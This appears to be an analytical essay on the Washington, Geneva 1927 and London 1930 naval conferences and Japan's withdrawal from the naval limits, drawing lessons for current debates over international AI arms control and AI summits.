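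Signing a treaty reassures other states only if hostile states are less likely to sign. According to Costlow, Katō Tomosaburō told colleagues that Japan would benefit from keeping the stronger Western powers tied to the capital ship ratio. During the talks, Japan's defence planners moved the United States from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one. If a state can sign for reasons like these, a conference's success shows that the deal suited its members but is weak evidence of their intentions.

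### Power and politics as the real causes

Realists explain international relations mainly by power and conflicting interests. Their best-known writer on arms control, the strategist Colin Gray, liked to say that it works best when states need it least. Friendly states can agree easily, but the United States does not need a treaty to protect itself from Britain or France. Hostile states do need limits, but the quarrel that led them to arm also prevents them from giving up any weapon that matters to it. On this view, arms control is either impossible or unimportant. Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) applies this argument to the naval treaties, which in his view reflected the state of international relations without changing it.

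Costlow sets out the case for the Washington conference in five lessons:

- Arms control usually confirms decisions that governments have already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, and Katō Tomosaburō wanted to scrap Japan's plan for a larger fleet because the country could not afford it.
- The capacity to build weapons counts as well as the weapons that exist. Japan and Britain were bargaining with American shipyards as much as with the American fleet.
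- Agreements need not improve relations, as Katō Kanji's outburst suggests.
- Limits on one weapon push competition towards others. The naval historian Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers.
- Agreements can restrain governments beyond their text. Congress hesitated to pay for new ships in the 1920s and 1930s because a later conference might limit or abolish them.

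In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, Maurer and Maurer (2023) give American power a still larger role. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that if the others did not agree and wanted a race, the United States would "go to it". Katō Tomosaburō and Britain's finance minister, Austen Chamberlain, both expected their countries to lose such a race. The treaty depended on the wish to save money as well as on American power. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and in Washington Senator William Borah pushed Harding into calling the conference. The treaty system lost both supports in the 1930s, when the Depression turned Americans inward and Japan's naval leaders decided that American industry would matter little if American politicians would not use it.

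Maurer and Maurer use the case to explain why they doubt that the United States, Russia and China can limit their nuclear weapons together. Three-sided bargains are hard because a limit that seems fair between two powers may leave one of them exposed to the third. Britain and Japan, for example, were allies, and the naval treaty allowed them a combined 840,000 tons of capital ships against America's 525,000. The powers dealt with this at the same Washington conference by replacing the alliance with agreements that included the United States.

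That part of the settlement poses a problem for Gray's argument. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties*, a study of naval arms control between the wars, distinguishes limits that come with a settlement of political disputes from purely technical limits. Gray's argument works well against technical limits between enemies. It is weaker if governments can negotiate about their political disputes and their weapons at the same conference, because the meeting may then change the hostility that, on Gray's account, decides its result.

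His paradox is also difficult to test. If a treaty succeeds, he can say that its members were friendly enough not to need it, and if it fails, that they were too hostile to keep it. To test the claim, a historian would need evidence of how hostile the states were before they met. Many rivals are also neither friends nor determined enemies. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Cold War superpowers agreed to arms reductions while still competing, with each side taking steps on condition that the other did the same. He thinks the great powers could begin with similar steps on AI. Realists can point to the timing of the Cold War agreements. Costlow notes that the American approach to a major nuclear treaty signed in 1987 had hardly changed since 1983, while the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

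The realist case is also inconsistent. Costlow's first lesson is that conferences confirm what governments have already decided, but in his fourth and fifth he credits the Washington treaty with changing what navies built and what Congress would pay for. Dodge likewise borrows Gray's view that arms control is impossible or unimportant, then blames arms control for leaving democracies weaker. A treaty that made Britain and America less ready for war was important. The claim that arms control restrains the wrong side is serious, but it implies that conferences have effects.

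Political scientists have drawn more limited warnings from the same history. One is that governments should not sign limits that lack lasting public support. Another is that they should not assume public opinion will restrain an undemocratic rival as it restrains them. Ernest May lists Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) among the works behind these two warnings. Both concern the conditions for a good agreement, so they do not rule one out.

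### The same argument applied to AI

In 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, brought the naval case into the debate about AI with *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The paper recommends talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but opposes any enforceable limit on AI. Its two historical warnings are the naval treaty, which Japan left openly, and the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke in secret. In both cases, it argues, the states that kept their word lost ground to the state that did not. It considers AI worse on both counts because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain" and nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

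In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) consider it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states could count and cap, because the same model might write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email or help design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference. They also believe that China wants international rules because it intends to break them and because rules would slow the Americans while China catches up. They propose instead that the United States deny China advanced chips, the tools for making them and cloud access to them.

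Their evidence for China's intentions is indirect, consisting of China's conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. Their remedy, export controls, is also hard to reconcile with their doubts about verification. They write that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, but export controls work only if officials know where the chips are. They admit that current controls leak, and cite a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men over servers containing restricted chips. Unilateral denial has the same weakness as a treaty unless better policing can keep track of chips, in which case chips might also serve as a rough unit for an agreement.

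R Street's objection mostly doesn't apply to the present AI summits, because non-binding declarations are about as far as it wants governments to go. But it would object to the institutionalists' hope that loose promises will gradually become exact ones.

### Was tonnage a reliable measure, and did Japan gain?

The ton was a less reliable measure than R Street's comparison implies, because governments declared their own tonnages. Germany, which was outside the 1922 treaty but had accepted other limits on its ships, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced 41,700, and the cruiser *Admiral Hipper* at 10,000 tons when it displaced 14,475. Dodge recounts that the head of planning at the British Admiralty called the signatories' good faith the main safeguard against such breaches. The British learned the full truth about the *Bismarck* seventeen months after they had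 sunk it. AI is much harder to check than warships were, because a navy could understate a battleship's weight but could hardly hide the ship.

Verification also had little to do with Japan's exit, since Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. R Street blames both of the failures it discusses on the difficulty of checking compliance and the mild consequences of defecting, but only the second could apply to Japan.

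Historians disagree about whether the treaty favoured Japan, which later left it. According to Costlow, most think Japan gained more than any other country from the Washington conference. It gained because the treaty restricted American shipbuilding, a restriction that Japan ended by leaving. Maurer and Maurer call Japan's later building programme self-defeating, since the United States responded in the late 1930s by ordering a fleet that Japan could not hope to match.

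R Street's account fits the years just before the war better. John Maurer, who co-wrote the 2023 article, has also argued that Britain and the United States rearmed so slowly that Japanese planners in 1941 had a reason to strike before the two countries caught up. Japan did have an advantage, but in a September 1941 paper its government expected the American navy to pull ahead after autumn 1942.

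It is less clear how far the treaty caused that delay. The United States sometimes built less than the treaty allowed, so the ceiling cannot explain the shortfall. Isolationism, the Depression and the hope of further agreements all contributed. R Street also looks only at Japan, although the two largest navies in 1922 were British and American. Hall argues in *Britain, America and Arms Control, 1921-37* that the treaties controlled competition in battleships and other major warships, and played a major part in the peaceful transfer of leadership from the British Empire to the United States. On that reading, the signatories that complied gained a great deal from each other.

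These verdicts have tended to follow the mood of the time. May says writers in the 1920s admired Hughes's boldness, while those in the 1930s and 1940s saw wishful thinking. As the Cold War was ending, a U.S. Naval Institute article (July 1991) cited the naval treaties as an example of the mutual benefits of arms control at sea. Costlow, Dodge and Trachtenberg wrote during a period of rivalry with Russia and China, and all three published through the National Institute for Public Policy, which favours stronger American nuclear forces. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

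### Would smaller meetings do better?

Another complaint is that the AI summits are too large. During the New Delhi summit, the London research institute Chatham House published *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which judged the event too crowded, with too many agendas, to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people. Chatham House wanted experts and regional groups to hold smaller meetings and develop solutions that large summits could later spread. It hoped that bodies led by scientists would make the subject less political and build trust between rival blocs.

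Small meetings reduce the problem of audiences, because participants can try out a compromise without making a public promise. They also suit technical questions on which most ministers have no view. But small size alone did not ensure agreement at the naval conferences, since the smallest of the four, Geneva in 1927, was the only one that produced no treaty.

Experts can also bring their own politics. Naval officers had more say in negotiations after the Washington conference, and May thinks this contributed to the slow progress on other types of warship. Independent scientists have less at stake than admirals, but those employed by a company or a state institute may be less free. Chatham House concedes that many efforts at international governance will make no progress without support from the United States and China, which a small group of experts cannot provide.

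### Where the three views part

Institutionalists and their critics can both explain a conference that ends in agreement among satisfied powers. They differ on what to expect when talks fail, a member wants to leave, or rivals have to reveal something of value.

| Point in dispute | If meetings build shared expectations | If meetings harden divisions | If meetings record power and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
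| After a failed conference | Governments prepare better and meet again | Suspicion and building increase and stay high | Building follows budgets and interests that existed before the talks |
| When a member wants to leave | Fear of losing future cooperation delays or softens its exit | Public demands make a compromise harder | It leaves once it expects to do better alone |
| Successive texts | They become more exact and rivals keep signing | Governments refuse to sign, or the wording becomes vaguer | They bind states only to what they already intended |
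| Technical work between meetings | Common measures develop and survive political quarrels | Experts do better out of public view | Sharing stops where it would give away an advantage |
| Talks between the strongest powers | They build on what the wider meetings have agreed | They make more progress in private | They decide what matters, whatever the wider meetings do |

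## Did the failed Geneva conference of 1927 do lasting harm?

Britain and the United States left the Geneva conference of 1927 without a treaty and on worse terms than when they arrived, but in 1930 they agreed to limit the ships they had quarrelled over. The failure may have soured relations until new leaders repaired them, or both governments may have learned from it what they had to settle before meeting again.

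### A conference without preparation

The 1922 treaty had limited capital ships, so navies competed in cruisers instead. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, reports that in 1926 the British Empire had 63 cruisers built or under construction, Japan 43 and the United States 40. Of the new 10,000-ton type, the largest the treaty allowed, Britain was building eleven, Japan six and the United States two. To save money, President Calvin Coolidge left three cruisers out of his budget. Congress put them back, and in February 1927 supporters of a bigger navy tried to authorise ten more. On 10 February Coolidge invited the other four naval powers to a conference on the smaller warships.

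France refused to take part because it would not discuss navies separately from armies and air forces, which a League of Nations commission was already considering. Italy gave the same reason, but hinted that it might come if the talks accepted Italian equality with France as their starting point. Both countries sent only observers.

The three governments that attended held no serious talks beforehand. Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval delegate, had visited London in 1926 and left believing that the head of the Royal Navy, Earl Beatty, accepted the Washington ratios for almost every type of ship. The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, then drew up a plan that did not assume those ratios. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) explains that Beatty did not want to show the plan to anyone in advance because he thought the Americans had "scored tremendously at Washington"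 by keeping their proposals secret until the opening day. But Hughes's surprise had been an offer to scrap American ships, and the US Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, noted that the Americans had nothing comparable to offer in 1927.

Naval officers also had more influence than at Washington. Hugh Gibson, the ambassador to Belgium, led the American delegation, and his naval advisers outranked most of the diplomats. Britain sent two ministers: William Bridgeman, who was responsible for the navy, and Viscount Cecil, a strong supporter of the League of Nations. Vice-Admiral Frederick Field came with them, and Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded Britain's main fleet in the First World War, represented New Zealand. Admiral Viscount Saitō led the Japanese delegation.

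### Why seventy small cruisers and 25 large ones did not fit together

British planners wanted 70 cruisers, 25 for a fleet of 15 capital ships (five for every three) and 45 to protect trade along the empire's sea routes. About 12 of those 45 would be refuelling or under repair at any moment, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of shipping routes, or roughly one for every 2,400 miles. Britain could not afford 70 large cruisers, so it wanted everyone to build small ones. It proposed a fixed ratio for the 10,000-ton type and a maximum of 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns for all later cruisers.

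The US Navy had few overseas bases, so it wanted long-range cruisers, and it wanted them to carry 8-inch guns. Many British merchant ships could carry 6-inch guns in wartime. Some Americans suspected that if every new cruiser had 6-inch guns, the merchant fleet would give Britain a large reserve of useful warships.

On 5 July Jones said that the United States would discuss no more than 400,000 tons of cruisers for each of the two largest navies, and claimed the right to 25 ships of 10,000 tons. Those 25 alone would take up 250,000 tons. The next day Field said that Britain needed seventy cruisers, and the British soon specified 15 large ones and 55 small ones. If all of them were of the maximum size, the British total would be

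15 × 10,000 + 55 × 7,500 = 562,500 tons

Britain could have fit seventy ships into 400,000 tons only if its 55 small cruisers averaged about 4,500 tons each. Kellogg saw estimates of the British requirement ranging from 462,000 to 596,000 tons, and told the British ambassador that accepting such figures would make the administration a "laughing stock". Hall takes much of this from the conference records and from American cables listed in the U.S. State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

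The British and American governments both said they accepted parity, or equality between their navies, but they meant different things by it. The Americans meant equal tonnage at a low level, with each navy free to choose the size of its ships. In an answer in Hansard (1927), the record of debates in Parliament, the British government complained that the Americans wanted as many of the largest cruisers as they liked within the total. The British meant that the United States could build seventy cruisers too if it wished. The Americans had come to Geneva to cut spending, so permission to build a larger fleet was worth little to them.

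Each side's case had weaknesses. Submarines had been the main danger to British trade in the First World War, and destroyers had countered them better than cruisers had. Britain had also laid down 14 cruisers with 8-inch guns since 1922 but was now asking others to give up guns of that size. Beatty said Britain absolutely needed seventy cruisers, but he admitted in private that the figure rested on the estimated strength of other navies. The US government had plans for only 18 large cruisers, and Kellogg first heard the figure of 25 from the British ambassador.

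### How the talks broke down

The conference opened on 20 June with three plans. The Americans wanted to apply the ratio of 5:5:3 to the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and the British. The British gave no totals and unexpectedly asked to reopen the limits on battleships. The Japanese proposed to limit fleets to existing ships plus those already planned. The Spectator, a London weekly, welcomed the British idea about battleships in *Naval Limitation* and thought an agreement would be a tremendous gain. The American delegates refused to discuss battleships before the general conference due in 1931, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927).

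The delegates came closest to a deal in mid-July. Junior members of the three delegations drafted a scheme on 12 July, and the British and Japanese developed it into a compromise. Britain and the United States could each have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000. Britain and the United States could each have 12 large cruisers, and Japan eight. Each navy could also keep a quarter more tonnage in ships past their normal service life, which would have helped Britain keep up its number of ships.

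Bridgeman and Cecil supported the compromise, and Bridgeman said that Field and the other naval advisers at Geneva accepted it too. But the Cabinet called both ministers home. Beatty rejected the scheme, and Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued that a breakdown would do little harm. On 27 July the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, read Parliament a statement in which he denied that Britain wanted to destroy equality of sea power with the United States, but refused to accept temporary equality in cruisers as "an immutable principle" (Hansard, 1927). This looked to the Americans like a retreat from parity.

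The American delegation had not wanted the compromise either. It advised Washington to refuse, and one of its admirals, Frank Schofield, rewrote the cable to leave out every argument for a concession. Earlier in July, Gibson had drafted a message suggesting 15 large cruisers instead of 25, which was three fewer than the United States accepted in 1930, but Jones and Schofield talked him out of sending it. Fanning quotes Schofield's view that the United States "could quite well afford to break up the conference" rather than sacrifice its interests.

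In the last days Allen Dulles, the American legal adviser, proposed a clause to solve the problem. A power that felt threatened by another's building could reconvene the conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty with a year's notice. Cecil wanted the clause to cover any new cruiser with guns above 6 inches, and threatened to resign if the Cabinet made no concession. The Cabinet rejected the clause on 3 August, the conference ended the next day, and Cecil then resigned.

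### The cruiser bill and the Anglo-French compromise

American supporters of a bigger navy were the first to use the failure. They brought Congress a bill for 71 new ships, including 25 large cruisers, costing about $740 million. Churches and peace groups fought it, and by the time the House of Representatives passed it in March 1928, it covered only 15 cruisers and one aircraft carrier. The failure did change some minds. Representative Charles Abernathy of North Carolina said that before the conference he would have voted against new ships. In April the US Navy's planners reported that Geneva had damaged relations with Britain, and they urged more work on the plan for a war against the British.

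Meanwhile Britain postponed two cruisers from its 1927 programme and cancelled one planned for 1928, partly to save money and partly, it seems, to weaken the case for the American bill. Distrust had increased, but the two countries were not yet in a naval arms race.

The second shock was a private deal between Britain and France. In July 1928 they agreed to support limits on cruisers with guns above 6 inches and on submarines above 600 tons, and to leave destroyers, other cruisers and smaller submarines unlimited. This would have capped the type of cruiser the Americans wanted while leaving Britain free to build as many small ones as it liked. Britain also dropped its objection to the way France counted trained army reserves, but didn't mention this in its official notice to Washington. In September one of William Randolph Hearst's American newspapers published a leaked French account of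 the deal. The US government rejected the proposal, and on Armistice Day Coolidge called for the cruiser bill to pass. The Senate approved it in February 1929 by 68 votes to 12.

Hall calls the act a course of naval rivalry "largely provoked by the British Government". The order of events suggests that the secret deal of 1928 provoked the act more than the failure at Geneva in 1927 did. In the eight months after Geneva, Congress cut the bill from 71 ships to 16, and the bill won its large Senate majority only after the deal leaked. Geneva may still have been an indirect cause, since Fanning finds that the British turned to France partly because they feared isolation after the failed conference. Some new American cruisers were likely in any case, because Congress was already asking for ten, which is why Coolidge had called the conference.

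### From seventy cruisers to fifty

Relations began to improve before either government changed. In January 1929 Chamberlain hinted in public that Britain might accept naval equality with the United States. In April Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told Kellogg, who had just left office, that an agreement was possible. But Baldwin lost the election in May, and the new Labour prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had promised better relations with the Americans. President Coolidge had been too angry to do much, but his successor, Herbert Hoover, took office in March 1929 wanting to limit navies.

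MacDonald and the new American ambassador, Charles Dawes, began talks in June. They decided that politicians and diplomats should settle the principles and leave only the details to naval officers. Dawes said in a speech in London that he would expect a commission of naval experts to fail. In July MacDonald treated equality between the two navies as settled. Although there was no treaty yet, he stopped work on two British cruisers, and Hoover responded by delaying three American ones.

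On 29 July MacDonald asked for sixty British cruisers, and the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, saw hardly any change from the numbers at Geneva in 1927. On 8 August MacDonald lowered the figure to fifty. This was a smaller concession than it looked, because if Britain built no cruisers beyond those already under way, age would reduce its force to 49 by 1936. Still, fifty was twenty fewer than the Admiralty had called an absolute minimum two years earlier.

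The Americans also shifted their position. Their authorised programme came to 23 large cruisers, and MacDonald wanted them to stop at 18. On 11 September Hoover called the General Board, the senior officers who advised on warships, to the White House and pressed them to accept a smaller fleet. By then the British total stood at 339,000 tons and the American at 315,000. The two sides differed only over whether the United States would have 21 large cruisers, or 18 plus a few more small ones. They had also looked for a "yardstick" to compare large and small cruisers but did without one.

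MacDonald sailed to America at the end of September and talked with Hoover at the White House and at the president's camp on the Rapidan river in Virginia. They still disagreed about cruisers but made progress on other ships, and the visit was popular with the American public. On 7 October Britain sent out invitations to a five-power conference in London.

### What the London conference agreed

The American delegation of 1930 consisted of politicians and diplomats, with naval officers as advisers. Its chief naval adviser, Admiral William Pratt, saw uses for cruisers with 6-inch guns and thought the United States would never fight Britain. The General Board disagreed, and so did Jones, whom Hoover had also sent to London. The delegates heard both sides and voted on 4 February for 18 large cruisers. They feared that if they insisted on 21, Japan would ask for more, and then Australia and New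 Zealand would too. Jones filed a minority report and went home.

A five-power agreement on smaller warships proved impossible. France wanted a promise of help if it came under attack, and would not accept equality with Italy, which would accept nothing less. Both signed other parts of the treaty but took no limits on cruisers, destroyers or total submarine tonnage. The other three powers accepted these limits, in tons:

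| Type of ship | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The Americans also agreed not to complete the last three of their large cruisers before 1936, so until then Japan's 12 would face 15 American ones. The treaty extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and took nine capital ships out of the fighting fleets, five of them British, three American and one Japanese.

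Another clause let any of the three exceed its limits if warship building by a country outside the group threatened its security, and the other two could then expand in proportion. Like Dulles's clause of 1927, it made limits easier to accept by offering a way out. But it covered building by outsiders such as France and Italy, while Dulles's clause was meant to reassure Britain and the United States about each other.

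For cruisers, the result lay between the positions of 1927. Britain's 339,000 tons were far below what seventy cruisers would have required. The American total of 323,500 tons was higher than the 300,000 that the United States had proposed at Geneva as the upper limit. Hoover had hoped for reductions but had to settle for a level that allowed the US Navy to build more cruisers.

### The work that survived the failure

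Much of the 1930 treaty came from the failed conference. By 8 July 1927 the technical committee at Geneva had agreed on rules for the less controversial ships, and many of them reappeared in London with small changes. Fanning describes the 1927 terms:

| Subject | Provisional agreement at Geneva, 1927 | London treaty, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest destroyer | 1,850 tons | 1,850 tons |
| Share of destroyer tonnage in ships above 1,500 tons | 16% | 16% |
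| Largest destroyer gun | 5 inches | 5.1 inches |
| Largest submarine | 1,800 tons | 2,000 tons, with a few exceptions |
| Service life of a submarine | 13 years | 13 years |
| Small surface ships outside the limits | Under 600 tons, if slow and lightly armed | Up to 600 tons |

These similarities are good evidence that the 1927 meeting was useful, because the negotiators of 1930 did not have to start again on destroyers and submarines. They also support Fanning's view that Geneva cleared the air. After seven weeks of argument, each government knew how many cruisers the other wanted and why. Bridgeman expected people to see in time how much the delegates had agreed on.

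Even the worst publicity of 1927 eventually helped supporters of naval limitation. American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who attended the Geneva conference and gave journalists material hostile to Britain. In August 1929 he sued the shipbuilders for more than $250,000 in unpaid fees. Hoover ordered an investigation and used the scandal to discredit opponents of a new agreement just before MacDonald's visit.

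The failure was still not necessary. The governments could have learned the same things more easily through private talks in the spring of 1927, as they did in the summer of 1929. Because Geneva was badly prepared, its failure was weak evidence of a rival's intentions, but Kellogg and Coolidge took it as a sign of British bad faith.

### Why the second attempt worked

Historians broadly agree on the causes of the failure but weigh them differently. Hall treats poor preparation as the most obvious contributory cause and the clash between absolute needs and parity as the basic one. Fanning puts more weight on the two leaders, Coolidge and Baldwin. Warren Harding had badly wanted a treaty in 1921, but in 1927 Coolidge was on holiday in South Dakota and told Kellogg to "let blame fall where may". Baldwin showed little more interest.

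Preparation explains part of the difference between 1927 and 1930. Four months of talks before the London conference cut the gap between Britain and the United States to three ships, and the delegates closed it within the first two weeks. France and Italy received regular reports on those talks but took little part in the bargaining, and their quarrel remained unsettled. But preparation alone might have achieved little in 1927. If Britain had revealed its demand for seventy cruisers in March of that year, Coolidge might have cancelled the conference.

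Civilian control also helped, although naval officers were not always the ones who blocked agreement. In July 1927 the British naval advisers at Geneva accepted the compromise with Japan, and civilians in the Cabinet, led by Churchill, helped Beatty defeat it. Naval officers continued to resist after civilians took charge. Hall, citing the historian David Carlton, describes the American experts of 1929 as delaying and obstructing the talks. They had less effect because Hoover was willing to overrule them.

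The change of leaders is the best single explanation for the timing of the recovery, but it doesn't explain the whole recovery. Baldwin and Chamberlain were already looking for a settlement before they lost office. Hoover and MacDonald were more willing to make concessions to reach one, with the Americans accepting fewer large cruisers and the British accepting a smaller cruiser fleet overall.

The Depression did less to bring about the London treaty than many accounts suggest. By the time Wall Street crashed in late October 1929, MacDonald had already given up twenty cruisers and Britain had sent out the invitations. Falling government revenue probably made it easier for the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in July 1930 by 58 votes to nine.

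Public support mattered throughout, consistent with the warning about it that May traces partly to Robert Kaufman's book. In America, many of the voters and churches that helped to shrink the cruiser bill also favoured a treaty. They supported limits more firmly than they supported building up to them. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) notes that in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942. Stimson later blamed this on Congress, the president and public opinion rather than the treaty.

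### Shared expectations between 1922 and 1930

The record of the three largest navies is good by the first of the three signs. The United States, Britain and Japan came to every conference and signed both treaties. France and Italy stayed away in 1927 and refused the main limits in 1930, so the group with shared rules shrank from five countries to three.

The texts became much more specific after the Geneva conference failed. From 1930 an outsider with a list of ships could check whether any of the three largest navies had exceeded its totals. If meetings hardened divisions, as one theory holds, the wording should have become vaguer.

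The governments' actions are harder to interpret as evidence of what they expected from each other. Between 1922 and 1927 the British, American and Japanese navies all built or planned the largest cruisers the Washington treaty allowed, which suggests that none of them expected the others to hold back. In July 1929 MacDonald and Hoover each stopped or delayed ships before reaching an agreement. This is the clearest case of restraint based on an expectation about the other side, although both men also wanted to save money and could have resumed building.

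The failed conference damaged relations between Britain and the United States for about two years. Comparing naval planning papers from before and after August 1927 would be a better test of the harm. The American planners' report of April 1928 is evidence that the harm was real. To show that it lasted, a historian would need similar assessments from after 1930, or evidence that British and American admirals were still planning their fleets mainly against each other. They probably were not, since Admiral Pratt, who did not expect a war with Britain, became head of the US Navy in September 1930.

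The harm may have lasted longer in Japan, whose delegates had spent much of the Geneva conference trying to mediate. Afterwards the Japanese naval staff set up a committee to study future building. Fanning writes that its report, which the navy's leaders approved in March 1929, named the United States and Britain as the main enemies and suggested abandoning the Washington limits. The failure at Geneva gave officers who disliked the treaties another reason to plan for a future without them, though it did not create the navy's demand for 70% of American strength, which dated from before 1921.

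## Could regular meetings hold Japan, which wanted to leave?

In 1929, the officers who wanted to abandon the naval limits were only one faction within the Japanese navy. Over the next five years, they defeated the admirals who supported the treaties and made sure that no prime minister could overrule the navy again.

### How the treaties lost their supporters in Tokyo

The navy had two headquarters. The Navy Ministry, whose minister sat in the cabinet, handled money and appointments, while the Naval General Staff planned for war and reported directly to the emperor. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the conflict between them. The ministry's leaders favoured limits, and opposition grew mainly among officers of the General Staff. Historians call the two camps the treaty faction and the fleet faction.

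The treaty faction took its main argument from Katō Tomosaburō, who died in 1923. Japan's naval spending had risen more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of the national budget. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Katō Tomosaburō concluded that avoiding war with America by diplomacy was "the essence of national defense". Katō Kanji, who was no relation, led the fleet faction. He had wept at Washington when Japan accepted 60%.

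By 1930 Katō Kanji was chief of the General Staff. Before the London conference he campaigned in public for 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, 70% in large cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Japan nearly got the first. Its limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines added up to 69.75% of the American total, about 1,300 tons short, or roughly one small destroyer. But it got only 60% in large cruisers and 52,700 tons of submarines.

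Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted the treaty because he expected Japan to lose a race to build warships. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article of December 2010, Henry Stimson hinted in London that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan. The emperor then told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and Katō gave way.

The quarrel was now about the constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces and, in a separate article, the power to fix their size. Hamaguchi's government held that the cabinet advised the emperor on size. Its opponents replied that a navy's size decides what its commanders can do, so the cabinet had no right to accept a figure that the General Staff opposed. Hamaguchi won, and the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body, approved the treaty. Six weeks later, in November 1930, a nationalist shot Hamaguchi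 at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following August.

In September 1931 army officers seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without the cabinet's approval, and the cabinet could not stop them. Young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. When the League of Nations condemned the conquest of Manchuria, Japan announced that it would leave the League.

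The navy then made Hamaguchi's victory impossible to repeat. In 1933, Hall reports, it forced senior officers who had backed the 1930 treaty into early retirement. New regulations gave the chief of the General Staff full responsibility for the size and composition of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule him. One senior admiral told the American naval attaché that Japan would demand parity at the 1935 conference and leave if the others refused.

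American shipbuilding also weakened the case for the treaties in Japan. At the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its construction limit under the 1930 treaty, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. As long as the United States did not build up to its limit, Japan had near equality. In March 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law authorising 102 ships, enough to bring the US Navy up to treaty strength by 1942. The United States could then regain its lead within the treaties, and Japan could not respond without breaking them.

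### The talks of 1934

Governments began preparing for the 1935 conference eighteen months ahead, which should have avoided the mistakes of Geneva 1927. In June 1934 Norman Davis, Roosevelt's chief disarmament negotiator, went to London to settle a common position with the British. Roosevelt wanted to renew the treaties for at least ten years and cut fleets by 20%. But the British, now worried about Germany as well as Japan, asked for seventy cruisers, including ten old ones. Ramsay MacDonald had given up the demand for seventy in 1929. The Americans were "greatly surprised and shocked", and the talks stopped in July without an agreement.

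British ministers also disagreed among themselves. Neville Chamberlain, the finance minister, wanted a pact with Japan because he did not think Britain could pay for both a fleet against Japan and an air force against Germany. The Admiralty wanted to work with the United States. The government settled on a "middle course" and sought a compromise that neither Tokyo nor Washington had asked for.

In Tokyo, senior naval officers petitioned their superiors in June to end the Washington treaty. They warned that younger officers might otherwise do something rash, a serious threat after the murder of Inukai. A Japanese captain told the Americans that no delegate who signed for the existing ratio could return to Japan to live. By 7 September the government had asked the emperor to approve ending the treaty that year and claiming equality. Its delegates reached London on 16 October, more than five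 weeks later.

Japan proposed a common upper limit, a single maximum tonnage for every navy. Britain and the United States, as the largest naval powers, would set the figure, and any other power could build up to it. Japan also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and large cruisers as offensive weapons, but keep submarines, which it classed as defensive.

On 7 November the British proposed a new treaty recognising that all the powers had equal status. Each power would then declare its building plans, supposedly of its own free will, but the declarations would be negotiated to keep the fleets close to the old ratio. Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador, politely refused. Japan could not accept equality in name while being bound to keep a smaller fleet. But he said Japan was still willing to negotiate on two parts of the old system, the advance notice of new ships and the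 ban on new Pacific fortifications.

Davis let the British try their formula because he expected it to fail and thought the failure would bring them closer to the United States. The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* for 1934, which summarises State Department telegrams, shows that in December Roosevelt favoured continuing the talks until the end of the month if necessary, so that Japan would take the blame for ending the treaty. Japan asked France and Italy to denounce the treaty too, but both declined. The talks adjourned on 19 December, and Japan gave formal notice on 29 December. The limits of 1922 and 1930 would both expire at the end of 1936.

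Two days before the notice, Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, told Washington in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that the most valuable result of the talks was closer cooperation between Britain and the United States. He also guessed that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments". The army and navy already took about 47% of Japan's national budget, and he expected Japan to seek a compromise once the United States had built up to its limits. He understood Japan's demand, but he was wrong about what Japan would do when the others refused it.

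### Britain's separate agreement with Germany

On 18 June 1935 Britain made a naval agreement with Germany outside the conference series. It allowed Germany to build a fleet of up to 35% of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage, with a higher share in submarines. The 35% limit came to about 400,000 tons, nearly four times the 108,000 tons that Hall gives as Germany's limit under the Treaty of Versailles.

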